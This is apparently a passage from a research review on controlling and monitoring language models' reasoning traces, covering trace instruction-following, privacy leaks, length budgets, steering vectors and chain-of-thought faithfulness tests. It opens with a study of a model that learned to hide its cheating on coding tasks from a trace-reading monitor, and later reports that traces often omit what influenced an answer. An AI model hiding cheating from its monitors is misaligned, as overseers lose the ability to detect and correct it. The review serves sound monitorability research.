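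They also tried the method on a smaller model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating beforehand and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A version of the model rewarded only for writing more produced traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

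Anwar and colleagues note that a model may score higher because it has changed its behaviour to something easier to describe, rather than because it has revealed what it was already doing. They also can't rule out that the training teaches a model to control its traces, although on the science questions they found no meaningful increase in that ability after allowing for length. If this holds more widely, developers could make traces more informative without making models better at controlling them.

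## How far models obey instructions about their own reasoning

Open-weight reasoning models mostly ignore instructions about their traces unless trained to follow them. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 has to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning. Its trace begins by restating the limit in a sentence that exceeds it: "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words". The model then gives the right answer, 15.

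### The same rules for traces and answers

ReasonIF, a test by Kwon and colleagues, has 300 items, each pairing a question with one instruction. The questions range from school arithmetic to competition maths and graduate-level science. The instructions are to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI", wrap the reasoning in JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Software checks whether each output complies.

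Kwon and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two versions of every item. In one version, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the model had to write out its reasoning again in the main response and follow the instruction there. On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of responses. Qwen3-235B did best in both versions, with 25.0% and 78.7%. Both versions required written reasoning, so the gap isn't simply a difference between long reasoning and short answers. But a model writing its response has usually already solved the problem in its trace, so it has less to do while following the instruction.

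Compliance varied greatly between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the user asked for. No model wrote a reasoning trace in JSON or in capitals, although gpt-oss-120b used JSON in 75% of its responses when the instruction applied to the response instead.

Models could earn part of some other scores without following the instructions. Every model scored above 27% on language, but 14 of the 52 language items asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. For the word limit, Kwon and colleagues ran the questions without any instruction, counted the words in each trace, and set the limit at the 20th percentile, so a model that ignored the limit would still score about 20%. The paper says at one point that each model had its own limit, but its appendix says the limits came from gpt-oss-120b, which writes the shortest traces. If the appendix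 is right, other models that ignored the limit could score below 20%.

Models also tended to comply less on harder questions. For each model, Kwon and colleagues compared compliance with accuracy across the five sources of questions, and the correlation averaged 0.78. Harder questions lead to longer traces, which leave more room for violations such as a stray comma. When the researchers controlled for length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but it barely changed for three of the others. These figures are rough because there are only five sources per model.

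The models might not have known which text counted as their reasoning. To check this, the researchers used an instruction that named the markers around the trace, but compliance hardly changed in the three models they tried. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again helped more, raising compliance by about 17 percentage points on average. No model reached 45%, though, and some second attempts met the word limit only because the model had less left to work out.

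These results may not hold for newer commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its trace, according to OpenAI.

### Choosing the language of a trace

DeepSeek-R1's perfect score on language may be partly due to its training, which rewarded it for keeping each trace in one language. The reward gave the model practice at this, though it didn't require the model to follow users' instructions.

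In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that controlling the language of a reasoning trace reduced accuracy. The control was also incomplete. In one set of tests involving Telugu, the share of the reasoning that was in Telugu ranged from 23% to 95%, and English often made up most of the rest. Someone who reads only Telugu may therefore have to choose between a less accurate answer and a trace they can't follow.

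### Keeping personal details out of a trace

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical instruction, which told models to replace any personal detail in their traces with a placeholder, such as `<age>` instead of the number. They gave eight open-weight models the profile of an invented user, which listed 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. The model had to decide whether to share one of these details in a particular situation, such as booking a restaurant table.

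Between 0.24% and 5.37% of traces contained a placeholder. This understates how often the models obeyed, because a trace that mentions no personal details doesn't need a placeholder. The share of traces that contained a real detail is a better measure. It ranged from 19% to 78%, and was about half for six of the eight models.

Green and colleagues then read 100 traces that had leaked something. In about three-quarters of them, the model had recalled the detail outright, with a sentence like "The user's age is 34". They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. In one output, DeepSeek-R1 closed its trace and refused to share the user's age, but then started reasoning again in its answer and gave the age as 41, mentioning the placeholder for it in the same sentence. On average, the models resumed reasoning in their answers like this in 5.55% of cases.

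Recalling the detail may also help a model make its decision. When software replaced every leaked detail with a placeholder before the model answered, the models shared appropriate details 8 percentage points less often on average. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did not clearly follow this pattern. In a further experiment, both took personal details from the original profile even when the trace gave something else.

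### Training models to comply

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on 238 of its own traces, rewritten to follow instructions. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and it began to write some traces in capitals and JSON, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

Puerto and colleagues trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They started with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b rewrite each reasoning trace to follow an instruction about its format, style or type of reasoning. One rewritten trace, for example, is written as a conversation between a teacher and a student. They made 1,000 of these examples, then a larger set that added instructions about answers, and a third set that also included instructions about both reasoning and answers.

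The training that most improved how well models followed instructions in their traces made them worse at following instructions in their answers. The share of instructions Qwen 3 8B obeyed rose from 39% to 76% in its traces but fell from 87% to 47% in its answers. Puerto and colleagues therefore used two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that software can attach to a model. One is active while the model writes its trace. When the trace ends, the software replaces it with the other, which makes the model better at following instructions in its answer. With this arrangement, Qwen 3 8B still obeyed 76% of instructions in its traces, and 86% in its answers.

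They measured compliance on two existing sets of instructions, IFEval and MathIF, and privacy on two further tests. One has secrets protected by passwords, and the other has real conversations that contain personal information. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Test | Traces before | Traces after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions obeyed, IFEval | 38% | 59% | 80% | 73% |
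| Instructions obeyed, MathIF | 34% | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Private details withheld, passwords | 25% | 64% | 83% | 71% |
| Private details withheld, conversations | 15% | 65% | 78% | 74% |

The improvement in privacy comes entirely from the traces. On average, answers leaked slightly more than before, which matters because readers see the answer directly but may not see a hidden trace. The smallest model accounts for much of the drop on the password test, but on the conversations, answers leaked more in five of the six models. Qwen 3 8B also wrote no trace for more than half of the conversations, and the researchers excluded those outputs from its privacy score.

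The clearest loss was in maths, where the share of problems solved fell in all six models, from an average of 38% to 22%. Models whose traces obeyed more instructions tended to solve fewer problems. On the password test, however, four of the six became slightly or considerably better at revealing the secret to someone who had the password. Puerto and colleagues attribute the losses partly to their small training set and partly to a conflict between following instructions and reasoning. The training examples may also have contributed, because they came from easy problems and the published ones are only a few lines long. A model that learns to write such short traces may do worse on competition maths whether or not it is following an instruction.

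### Why the untrained models scored higher

In their reasoning traces, Puerto and colleagues' models obeyed more than a third of the instructions before any training, over twice the average in ReasonIF. The two studies tested different models, but the choice of instructions probably explains much of the gap.

A reasoning trace can easily satisfy some benchmark instructions by accident. IFEval includes instructions to give at least 400 words or three mentions of AI (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *When Thinking Fails*). MathIF, introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), includes instructions to use a keyword such as "condition" or to write fewer than 500 words. A long trace will pass 400 words anyway, and a trace that restates the instruction will contain the keyword. A trace is very unlikely to be in JSON or capitals by accident, though.

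Puerto and colleagues also score more generously. When a question comes with two or three instructions, they give credit for each one separately, and they overlook small deviations in formatting. By contrast, the models in Nishimura-Gasparian's study obeyed only 2.9% of a different set of instructions before training. A compliance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which instructions were tested.

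### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers usually train models to follow instructions in their answers but don't reward them for doing so in their reasoning traces. Kwon and colleagues suspect this is why models follow instructions so much less often in their traces. This explanation would also fit DeepSeek-R1's good score on language.

Training a model to reason may even make it follow instructions less often than before. Fu and colleagues measured obedience in models' answers to 420 maths problems, each with one, two or three instructions. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every instruction on only 51% of the problems. Among the models they trained themselves, Qwen2.5-7B went from following all its instructions on 16.0% of problems to 7.6% after training to imitate long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning for correct answers. Its average maths score rose from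 13.6% to 32.8%. In the versions of the model that already specialised in maths, obedience fell by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance.

Reasoning before answering can make models less obedient, even without extra training. Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 out of 14 then followed fewer of IFEval's instructions. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models attended less to the words of the instruction when writing an answer after reasoning than when answering directly. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long reasoning trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B obeyed more often but solved fewer problems.

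A trace that should be in capitals usually breaks the rule within its first word or two, when the instruction is still close by, so distance can't explain the worst results for traces. The lack of a reward for following instructions in the trace is a better explanation, because the model has learned a habitual way to start a trace and nothing in its training has made that depend on what the user asks for.

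### When obeying gets in the way

Some instructions interfere with the reasoning a model needs to solve a problem. For example, a rule against writing down intermediate results would force the model to keep them in its activations, which may be impossible on long problems, according to the argument from depth.

The most extreme instruction is not to reason at all. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode in five models, set it to the minimum in Gemini 3 Flash, and told all six to answer directly without reasoning. They examined only text visible to users, so they could include closed models such as GPT-5.4. Another language model judged whether each output contained a step of reasoning before its answer, and people who checked a sample almost always agreed with its judgments.

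| Type of question | Visible reasoning, thinking off or minimal | Visible reasoning when also told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The models mostly obeyed when they were given a possible answer, but often disobeyed on open-ended problems, where they had to work one out. Obeying seems to have lowered accuracy on the open-ended problems, where it fell by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking mode was fully off. Accuracy changed much less on the other questions.

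The three types of question came from different tests, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote one set of maths questions in all three forms. With its thinking mode off and no instruction against reasoning, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 37% of the yes-or-no versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended ones. The form of the question therefore affects how often the model reasons visibly even when the maths is the same, perhaps because checking a proposed answer takes less written working than finding one.

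This is good evidence that models sometimes disobey an instruction because it conflicts with the task. That explanation is much less convincing for instructions to write in capitals or add a closing phrase, because following them removes no useful information from the trace.

### What small corrections can teach

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance on ReasonIF from 13% to 97% with corrections that averaged less than two tokens. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that models already have the ability to control their traces.

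In their method, the model starts writing, and an editor finds the first place where the text breaks the instruction. The editor is a simple program for rules about capitals and commas, and GPT-5 for rules that need more judgement. It replaces as little text as possible, and the model carries on from there until it breaks the instruction again. In one example, the user asks for reasoning in Chinese, but the model starts in English. The editor inserts a little Chinese, repeatedly if necessary, until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then gives its answer in Chinese too, although the user asked only for the reasoning in Chinese, so the editor also corrects the answer.

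If s is all the text before a mistake and y is the correction, training tries to reduce

−log P(y | s)

This makes the correction more likely at the point where the model went wrong. A second term discourages the model from changing how it writes everything else. The researchers tried the method with a fixed set of corrections to the untrained model's mistakes, and with fresh corrections to whatever mistakes the model was still making as it learned. They compared both with other kinds of training:

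| Training | Obeys on ReasonIF | Obeys new kinds of instruction | Solves olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own corrected traces in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's outputs in full | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Fixed corrections | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Fresh corrections | 97% | 34% | 59% |

One or two tokens can't teach a model Chinese or the rules of JSON, so Qwen3-32B must already have had most of the ability it needed. The reinforcement learning result supports this, because that method gives the model no examples to copy and can only strengthen behavior it sometimes shows already. A lack of ability is therefore a poor explanation for this model's failures to follow these instructions.

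The lack of a reward for obedience explains the results better. Once training favoured obedience, the model complied on new questions and, to a lesser extent, with new kinds of instruction, such as dividing a trace into labelled sections or comparing two approaches to a problem. The fixed corrections carried over to new kinds of instruction better than the fresh ones did. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest this is because the fresh corrections increasingly focused on mistakes the model still made with the six original instructions.

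The table also helps to explain the maths losses elsewhere. Qwen3-32B's score on the olympiad problems fell by 18 percentage points when it was trained to imitate GPT-5, but by only two to four when it was trained on its own traces with small corrections. Puerto and colleagues' models imitated DeepSeek-R1 traces that another model had rewritten, so some of their losses may also come from copying an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

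But Yakovleva and colleagues removed the instruction when they measured performance on the olympiad problems. Their result shows that a model can learn to obey without becoming much worse at maths in general. It doesn't show whether the model solves as many problems while obeying. It could solve fewer, especially when the instructions restrict what it may write down.

Ability matters more when an instruction asks for good work as well as a certain form. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to draft a response in its trace, check the draft against the user's rule, such as a ban on certain words, and revise it if necessary. The untrained model never completed this procedure, while the trained one did so in 92% of its outputs. When given a single rule of a kind it had trained on, the trained model obeyed it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained model. It did no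 better than the untrained model with other kinds of rule. When a draft broke a rule, most of the trained model's reviews missed the mistake. It noticed the problem and revised the draft in only 18% of 631 such cases.

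## Steering or withholding reasoning from outside

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its reasoning trace without relying on it to follow instructions. They can write part of the trace, alter the model's activations, block certain tokens, end the trace early or skip it. Most companies that sell access to closed models don't let customers do this, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models.

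### Writing into the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that adds sentences to a trace while the model is writing it. After each token, a program checks whether the trace ends with one of a list of trigger strings. If it does, the program adds a prepared sentence, and the model continues as if it had written that sentence itself. The trigger can be the marker that opens the thinking, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". If a user wants an itinerary without commas, the program might start the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas".

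In four open-weight models, this raised the share of answers that obeyed all of IFEval's instructions by 3 to 7 percentage points. Those instructions were about the answer, so the result doesn't show that the models would follow rules about the trace.

Another test hid an irrelevant instruction in the text that the model had to work on, and measured how often the model ignored it:

| Where the reminder to ignore it appeared | R1-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
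|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 34.8% | 22.2% |
| In the prompt | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| In the trace | 50.2% | 31.4% |
| In both | 66.4% | 43.4% |

QwQ-32B did better with a reminder only in the prompt than with one only in the trace, so putting the reminder in the trace isn't always better. The two models did best with reminders in both places, and the quality of their main work hardly changed.

In a safety test, starting the reasoning trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the share of harmful requests that DeepSeek's smaller models refused by about 40 percentage points. The sentence had less effect when inserted in the middle or near the end of the trace, perhaps because a line of reasoning is harder to redirect once it is well under way.

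### Stopping a trace or making it continue

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to set the length of a reasoning trace. To stop a trace at a limit, software adds the marker that closes the thinking, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". To extend a trace, it blocks that marker and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. The software adds "Wait", and the model rereads the word and counts three.

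Budget forcing kept a 32-billion-parameter model within its limit in all five test runs, while stating a token limit in the prompt worked in only two of five. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

Making the model continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, which is only two more of the exam's 30 problems. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that accuracy rises with length under budget forcing mostly because cutting traces short lowers scores. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), adding "Wait" lengthened traces from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

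Cutting a reasoning trace short often lowers accuracy less than one might expect. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 90.2% of MATH-500 when left to finish its traces. When software closed each trace after 4,000 tokens and asked for an answer, the model solved 82.4%. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it solved 74.2%.

The benefit of making a model answer when its token budget runs out depends heavily on the task. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B 4,000 tokens per question, and it usually ran out before answering. Making it answer then raised its accuracy by 56 points on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, but by only 9 points on AIME, a maths competition. GPQA is multiple-choice, so guessing would explain some of the difference. Still, the model had apparently done enough work to answer many of the science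 questions but few of the maths problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues also studied traces that the model ended on its own. They sampled repeatedly until a trace fit under a length limit, and accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suggest that the model writes short traces when it is on the right track from the start, and long ones when it makes mistakes and has to go back. A short trace can therefore be a good sign if the model ended it, even though it can be a bad sign if software cut it off.

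### Training a model to a budget

Developers can also train a model to meet a length limit stated in the prompt. This does rely on the model's cooperation, but the training rewards it directly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for N tokens" to each maths problem and used this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − tokens written|

If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that takes 2,000 gets a reward of 0.7, and a wrong answer gets 0 even if it is exactly the right length. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a similar model under budget forcing, which often cut the reasoning off in the middle.

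Its average length was within about 3% of the requested length on maths problems, and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. These figures compare the average for a whole set of problems with the target, so individual traces could be further off. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that their model couldn't reliably count tokens even when trained to, so the type of training seems to matter. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same rewards to train a larger model with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

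Training can also teach a length limit by accident. Reinforcement learning is expensive with long traces, so developers usually cap them, and a trace that reaches the cap without an answer earns nothing. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens and then tested it on AIME problems with different allowances:

| Tokens allowed in the test | Before training | After training |
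|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training helped a great deal up to the cap, but the model then gained almost nothing from a higher limit. When allowed 64,000 tokens, it used about 6,000 on average, compared with 27,000 before training. It lost only one or two points on science and coding questions with the same limit.

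The researchers tried to undo the effect in a version of the model trained with a 4,000-token cap. They removed its answer, added "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times per problem. The model wrote roughly 2,600 more tokens but solved no more AIME problems. They conclude that the training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop sooner. A user who gives such a model a larger token budget may therefore get neither a longer trace nor a better answer.

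### Banning "wait"

Much of a long trace consists of checking an answer that doesn't change. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* and found that 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. In those traces, the model proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

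One way to discourage this is to ban the words that introduce a recheck. Before picking each token, the software gives the banned ones such low scores that it almost never chooses them. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, did this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that it had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. They banned "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however":

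| Test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2% | 77.7% | 3,760 | 2,547 |
| AMC | 55.4% | 57.2% | 5,812 | 3,956 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8% | 20.1% | 7,410 | 5,694 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4% | 18.8% | 7,277 | 5,053 |

The paper gives overall averages of 43.9% and 44.0%, but its scores on the six tests average 41.5% and 40.9%. By either calculation, the ban changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also made responses about a third shorter.

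Ding and colleagues go further and argue that these words can trap a model in useless loops. Wrong responses contained twice as many of them as right ones. However, *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that models use such words more on harder problems, where they also make more mistakes, so the words need not cause the errors. Better evidence is that adding a single "wait" to traces that had none made another "wait" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. The 8,192-token limit on responses also favours the ban, since a model that rechecks less is more likely to finish within it.

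In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried a similar ban on larger models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. QwQ-32B's outputs on three maths tests became 16% to 31% shorter, and the changes in its accuracy ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain. The ban did more harm to a model that reasons about images, whose accuracy on one set of visual problems fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

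The ban doesn't stop models from checking their work. In one trace that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still rejected one solution to an equation because it didn't fit the problem, but did so without using the word "wait". Counting such words is therefore an unreliable way to measure how much a model rechecks.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering tries to change the behaviour itself. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 work on 500 tasks. Another language model labelled the passages where they backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an idea with an example. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a vector v:

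v = average activation around that behaviour − average activation overall

They did this at every layer and estimated where adding the vector would most change the model's next token. While the model was writing, they replaced the activation a at the chosen layer with

a + αv

A positive α should make the behaviour more common, and a negative α less common. On 50 new tasks, the vectors had both effects.

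*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a vector from a model that had not yet learned to write long traces and added it to the version that had. The second model backtracked more. The vector did not directly favour words such as "wait", which is evidence that it did not work simply by making the model more likely to write them.

Cheng and colleagues changed how much a model backtracks by steering its confidence in its answers. Each time the model proposed an answer in its trace, they added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number it was likely to give. They subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. Adding the resulting vector after an answer in the middle of a trace shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting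 it lengthened the rest by about 2,500. Accuracy changed little in either case.

Those tests relied on knowing where the model had proposed an answer. When the researchers instead applied a weak version of the vector from the first token, outputs became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. One model's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it became too confident while still deciding how to approach the problems. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the average accuracy loss but at least halved the reduction in length.

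### Answering without a trace

Software can make a model skip its reasoning trace by writing both the opening and closing thinking markers itself, with nothing or only a dummy sentence between them. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) used the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to its solution, which it still wrote out step by step.

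On two sets of formal proofs, skipping the reasoning trace did not lower accuracy and used less than a third of the tokens. When limited to about 700 tokens per problem, the model solved 51.3% of a set of competition problems without a trace and 28.9% with one, because a normal trace needs far more tokens. Without such a limit, skipping the trace usually lowered accuracy on competition maths and coding if the model had only one attempt.

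Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues used the same dummy sentence on other models:

| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, trace skipped | Tokens, normal | Tokens, trace skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 59.5% | 6,424 | 1,240 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 20.0% | 14,987 | 2,165 |
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 72.5% | 7,542 | 4,265 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 40.0% | 15,240 | 8,167 |
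| R1-distilled 1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 72.3% | 3,760 | 2,022 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 21.8% | 21.9% | 7,410 | 6,157 |

Qwen3-32B lost the most. It has a mode for answering without a trace, so it largely stopped reasoning. The other two models kept writing at length, and the smallest lost nothing on AIME 2024, where its outputs were nearly as long as before. QwQ-32B's losses may be somewhat exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues allowed only 10,000 tokens when they skipped the trace.

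A reasoning trace matters much less on easy questions. *AdaptThink* (2025) finds that an empty trace can be both more accurate and more efficient on simple problems, and that thinking helps notably only on challenging ones. This fits the losses Lei and colleagues found when they told models not to reason, which were much larger on open-ended maths than on yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

Effort settings are a milder option because they reduce thinking without necessarily removing it. Where the setting is only a line of text, as in gpt-oss, it still depends on the model following it. Customers of a closed model can compare the price and accuracy of its settings, but they usually can't see how each one changes the trace.

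### Absent traces and hidden ones

A customer who asks about the pens and sees only "£8" can't tell from the answer whether the model wrote a trace. If the service hid one, the model could still use all of it, so hiding it didn't change the computation or the answer, whereas if the software skipped the trace, the model had to answer without it. The customer may be able to tell which happened from the bill, because companies charge for hidden tokens.

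A model may still work through a problem when there is no trace. It can move its working into the answer, as the smallest model in the table seems to have done, or do a fair amount of it in its layers, as He and colleagues' small transformers did when they followed rotations.

Some tendencies also persist whether or not a model writes a reasoning trace. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B judge sources with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models trusted sources with specious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones.

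### What each method controls

Each method gives the software control over something different and leaves the rest to the model:

| Method | What it controls | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a sentence | The exact words at one point | Whether to use them |
| Closing the trace or adding "Wait" | Length | What to do with the space |
| Training to a budget | Length, approximately | How closely to keep to it and what to leave out |
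| Banning words | Which words can appear | Whether to recheck in other words |
| Adding a vector | How often a behaviour occurs | What to write when it does |
| Skipping the trace | Whether there is a separate trace | Whether to reason in the answer |

Controlling the words in a trace is the most exact method, but it can have little effect on the reasoning. A program could start a trace with "Twelve pens make four groups of three", and the model might still subtract 4 from 12. Steering acts more directly on behaviour but is less predictable. The same steering vector can have different effects on different problems, and applying it too strongly can produce text that never reaches an answer.

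Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches at points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to reconsider it. They either added a sentence expressing confidence in the answer or applied the confidence vector to the last token of the proposal. The vector was much better at preventing the next word from being "wait" or something similar, but the sentence was more likely to make the model end its trace soon afterwards. When a model was about to finish, strong steering with the vector was better at keeping it going than a sentence expressing doubt. They caution that being able to steer a model with this vector doesn't show that the model relies on the same internal signal without steering.

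## Whether the answer depends on what the trace says

A teacher who gives trace A a good mark is judging a piece of text. The mark also applies to how the model reached £8, but only if the model used that text to get there.

Each view predicts or requires something different about whether and how answers depend on traces. Nwadike and colleagues want to mark traces as reasoning, so they need answers to depend on the steps. Kambhampati and colleagues think a trace can help whether or not its steps mean anything, as swapped traces did in the mazes. People who deny that models infer can accept that answers depend on traces but still ask whether they do so in the right way.

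*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a trace. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer on its own, without the question. It is necessary if the model reaches its answer through the trace rather than directly from the question. Trace A is sufficient, since anyone who read it would answer £8, but it may not be necessary.

### Altering one step

Take the earlier example of a researcher who edits trace A to say that twelve pens make five groups. If the researcher also deletes the rest of the trace and lets the model continue, it might do one of three things:

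- It writes "Five groups at £2 make £10" and answers £10.
- It writes "Wait, 12 divided by 3 is 4" and answers £8.
- It writes "Four groups at £2 make £8" without comment and answers £8.

A model that continues as if the step had not been altered probably didn't use it. A model that corrects the mistake is easy to misclassify, because its answer doesn't change even though it must have processed the false step to correct it.

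The researcher could also leave trace A alone and change the question so that 3 pens cost £3. A model that still answers £8 is following the trace, and one that answers £12 is working from the question. As a control, the researcher could reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the model is responding to the wording.

Which step the researcher alters also matters. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the dependence shown in a model's behaviour with the dependence expressed in the text. Trace A presents £8 as the result of having four groups, so the £8 should depend on the number of groups. A trace can pass this test and still be inefficient if the model actually follows a detour that contributes nothing to the answer.

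Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers had another model introduce a mistake into the reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. The first model continued from there and worked out 6%, which wasn't one of the options. The edit changed its final answer to 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%.

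They also cut traces off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On a test of logical reading, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on the trace more there than on any other test except the algebra.

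### Influences that a trace leaves out

In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its trace mentions the hint. Anthropic credits the approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models' prompts. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 this way. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers concluded that reading traces is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least on tasks like these, which a model can do without a trace.

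These rates show that traces often leave out an influence, but not that the answers were independent of the traces. Suppose someone adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is £6" to the pens question, and the model writes "Twelve pens make three groups, so £6". The trace doesn't mention the professor, but the answer may still have depended on the trace. The suggestion may have led the model to miscount the groups, and the miscount may have led it to answer £6.

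Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. To measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace, they mix questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

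direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

Suppose the model answers £6 with probability 0.05 when given the original question and its original trace. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.15, a direct effect of 0.10. Using the original question with the trace the model wrote when the professor was in the question raises it from 0.05 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the professor's influence would then have come through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the professor.

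The professor's hint had a clear indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention it. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one when the prompt gave the answer away in metadata, but smaller when it marked the suggested option with black squares. In Qwen3-32B, the traces written after the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the model reached that answer in spite of its trace.

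Their other evidence is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one in k mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach about 89% by chance:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

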